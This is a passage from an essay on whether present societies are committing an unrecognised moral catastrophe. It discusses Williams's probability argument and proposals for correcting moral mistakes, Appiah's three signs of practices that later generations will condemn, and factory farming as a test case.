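The answer changes a great deal if the errors are not independent, even though each error has a 5 per cent chance in every row of the table. If all 15 always occurred together, there would be a 5 per cent chance of all of them and a 95 per cent chance of none. If no two could occur together, their chances would add up to 15 × 5, or 75 per cent, leaving a 25 per cent chance of none.

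| How the 15 possible errors are related | Confidence that none is occurring |
|---|---|
| They all occur together or not at all | 95% |
| They form five unrelated groups of three, and the errors in a group occur together | 77% |
| They are all independent | 46% |
| Fourteen form seven pairs of opposites that cannot both occur, and are otherwise independent | 45% |
| No two can occur together | 25% |

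Williams thinks his figure of 46 per cent is too generous to us, partly because many errors exclude each other. For example, a country can hardly punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But the table shows that such pairs of opposites make almost no difference. The figure would come close to 25 per cent only if nearly every error ruled out nearly every other, and being wrong about prisons does not rule out being wrong about foreign aid.

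Errors with a common cause matter more. If the capacity to suffer is what gives a creature moral standing, then factory farming, much fishing and many animal experiments may all be wrong together. If distance does not weaken our duties to strangers, we probably give too little aid and turn away too many migrants. Someone whose doubts fall into a few such groups should be more than 46 per cent confident that there is no catastrophe. If each group had a 5 per cent chance of containing one, she would need 14 unrelated groups before a catastrophe became more likely than not. Williams could reply that a full list would have many more than 15 possible errors, and that some of them are far more likely than 5 per cent.

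The 5 per cent figure is doubtful. A critic in the 2025 discussion objected that people estimate small probabilities badly and inconsistently, so a long enough list will always produce an alarming total. If the woman divides her doubt about prisons into doubts about long sentences, solitary confinement and bail, each at 5 per cent, her total doubt rises although she has learned nothing. If she were 99 per cent confident about each of the 15 practices, her confidence that she was right about all of them would be 86 per cent.

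The critic also said that the chances of the separate evils should not add up to more than the chance of any evil at all, but that is true only if no two can occur together. With two coin tosses, the separate chances of heads add up to 1, but the chance of at least one head is 3/4. The complaint about the estimates is stronger, because nobody can check whether the right figure for divorce is 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent.

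Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, reach a similar conclusion without multiplying small probabilities. They list moral outlooks and what each would condemn in the present world. Most religious views hold that most people follow the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year. People who think foreigners matter equally point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and socialists point to extreme inequality. We don't need to know which of these outlooks is right to conclude that, if any of them is, something has gone badly wrong.

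Moorhouse and MacAskill leave people who are broadly satisfied with modern liberal societies off their list. They also use "catastrophe" more loosely than Williams does, to mean the loss of a large part of what the world could have been. A conservative who regrets falling marriage rates may be right, but this harm is not nearly as severe as death or slavery.

### Preparing for an unknown mistake

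People can hedge against some possible moral errors. Someone who is unsure whether animals matter can stop eating them. Hedging makes most sense when the safer option requires little sacrifice. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that abortion is probably not murder, but he would strongly support making it much rarer if that could be done with little sacrifice, because even a 5 per cent chance that it is murder alarms him.

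Williams thinks hedging cannot protect us from moral mistakes in general. We may be fighting too many foreign wars, but we may also be failing to rescue people from tyrants. Money a government spends on conservation cannot also feed the hungry. Nobody can hedge against an error that nobody has thought of. Doing as little as possible would not be safe either, since we may have duties to act.

He therefore proposes that we prepare to correct the mistake, whatever it turns out to be. We should learn faster about both facts and morality. In his example, a philosopher knows that it is wrong to kill self-aware beings unnecessarily, a biologist knows that dolphins are self-aware, and an engineer can design a net that spares them. The dolphins benefit only once these people combine their knowledge and persuade the fishermen or a legislature. In Williams's account, knowledge passes from experts to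 everyone else, whereas Anderson would also want to hear from the people whom the practice harms.

We should also be able to change quickly once we discover a moral mistake. If Americans decided that they must all become vegan, half a million meat workers would need new jobs, and the change would be harder to pay for if the country were deep in debt. Williams recommends saving for moral emergencies, and passing laws that lapse unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery.

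Williams's argument does not identify the mistake, so it gives little guidance about what to do. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) calls his advice too vague and also risky to follow. Moral revolutionaries have seized power and ruined their societies, and a rigid constitution can protect people from them. The rigidity Williams fears also makes the American ban on slavery hard to repeal, and few people would want repeal to be easier. If some moral knowledge is secure, we could use it to limit reform, for example by giving priority to preventing suffering. Reform would then probably be more cautious than Williams wants.

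The objection works better against some of his proposals than others. Savings would be useful in most emergencies, and a legislature can reverse a law that allows other laws to lapse. But Williams also thinks faster progress could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war. If there were reason to think it would help, he would consider reducing privacy and shifting medical care away from prolonging the lives and easing the suffering of the old and dying. He accepts that future generations may need to reverse such measures. Many people would say neglecting the dying is itself the kind of serious moral mistake he warns about.

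### Appiah's three signs

Someone who wants to find the mistake needs to know where to look. In September 2010 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah suggested three signs that future generations will condemn a practice, in a *Washington Post* article that Patheos' *Today’s moral blind spots* quotes:

1. People have already heard the arguments against it.
2. Its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity rather than offer a moral argument.
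3. Its supporters avoid learning facts that would make them face what they are part of.

He drew the signs mainly from slavery. The case against it was centuries old, its defenders asked how anyone could grow cotton without slaves, and people who ate sugar that slaves had produced did not think about where it came from.

Kavvanah's *What will future generations condemn us for?* (2010) reproduces a passage in which Appiah applied the signs to factory farming. Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. Appiah says that people who eat factory-farmed bacon rarely defend it morally and that they avoid stories about slaughterhouses.

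People who accept factory farming put cheap meat and eggs above the welfare of the animals. Some do so only because they believe that chickens feel very little, and research on chickens could change their minds. Others believe that chickens suffer and still think that cheap food matters more. Critics say this second view gives suffering too little weight and conflicts with most people's belief that cruelty to a dog is wrong. Factory farming has harmed the animals from the start, but they cannot describe the harm, so people learn about it mainly from investigators and scientists.

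The case against factory farming rests on its scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that tens of billions of animals live in misery each year, and think their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries. That comparison depends on how much a hen's misery counts against a person's happiness, which nobody knows how to measure.

The best defence is that cheap eggs and chicken matter a great deal to poor families, that people's interests count for more than animals', and that we cannot be sure how much a hen experiences. This is a moral argument, so not every defender shows Appiah's second sign. The appeal to necessity is less convincing because, as Appiah noted, the European Union had already banned many of the worst conditions that the United States allows, and Europeans still eat meat.

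Some meat-eaters have thought about what they eat and still reject the arguments for veganism. In *Presentism and veganism*, John Q (2023) says that he has heard vegans' arguments and disagrees with them. But he condemns cruel farming and tries not to buy its products, so his view does not help defenders of factory farms.

### How many false alarms the signs would raise

Appiah warned that people at the time may find it hard to tell a movement like abolitionism from one like the campaign to ban alcohol. His three signs do not separate them well, because drinking in America showed all three in 1910, yet few people now regard having an ordinary glass of beer as a moral horror. Americans had heard the case against drinking for decades, drinkers could appeal to custom and human nature, and many preferred not to think about the families alcohol had ruined.

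People also find the signs wherever they already suspect a wrong. Appiah found all three in American prisons and wrote "Check, check and check," as Afflictor reports. Patheos says they apply most clearly to abortion, which Appiah did not mention. Many defenders of abortion do make the moral argument that a woman has a right to decide what happens in her body, but an opponent may not consider it a good one. Green (2010), in *What will future generations condemn us for?*, accepts Appiah's candidates and adds several others, including the world's toleration of mass hunger alongside mass obesity.

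Even fairly good signs of grave moral error would raise many false alarms if such errors are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 disputed practices are terrible, and that the signs appear in 8 of those 10 and in 30 of the other 90. Someone who relied on the signs would suspect 38 practices and be right about only 8, or 21 per cent.

Some moral errors would also lack these signs. Big Think's *The March of Moral Progress* quotes a prediction from a blog at *The Economist* that most of us would be surprised by what our grandchildren condemn. If so, we have not yet heard the arguments against those practices. Chinese mothers who bound their daughters' feet did not avoid the facts, since they had suffered the same pain. Even slavery does not fit perfectly, because many American slaveholders defended it on moral grounds, citing the Bible.

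First Things' *Moral Blind Spots* argues that slavery differed from drinking because it denied the worth of a group of human beings, and that Appiah overlooked this difference. A test based on it would remove the false alarm about alcohol. But the test would also exclude animals from the start, and the dispute over factory farming is about whether excluding them is a mistake.

Appiah's signs are meant to predict what people will condemn, which may differ from what is wrong. Econlib (2013) quotes Hanson predicting that morality will probably move back towards the values of traditional farmers. If he is right, our descendants may condemn us for having few children and see nothing wrong with how we treated pigs. Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, distinguishes what later people happen to think from what people would think after real moral progress. Only the second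 would be evidence that we are wrong, and nobody can observe it in advance.

The signs may still help people decide what to examine first, and avoidance is the easiest one to act on. A woman who buys cheap eggs can find out how the hens live. If she is horrified and stops buying the eggs, her choice probably depended on not knowing. If she watches a film of the hens and keeps buying the eggs, she is no longer ignorant, but her critics will say that she still values the hens too little.
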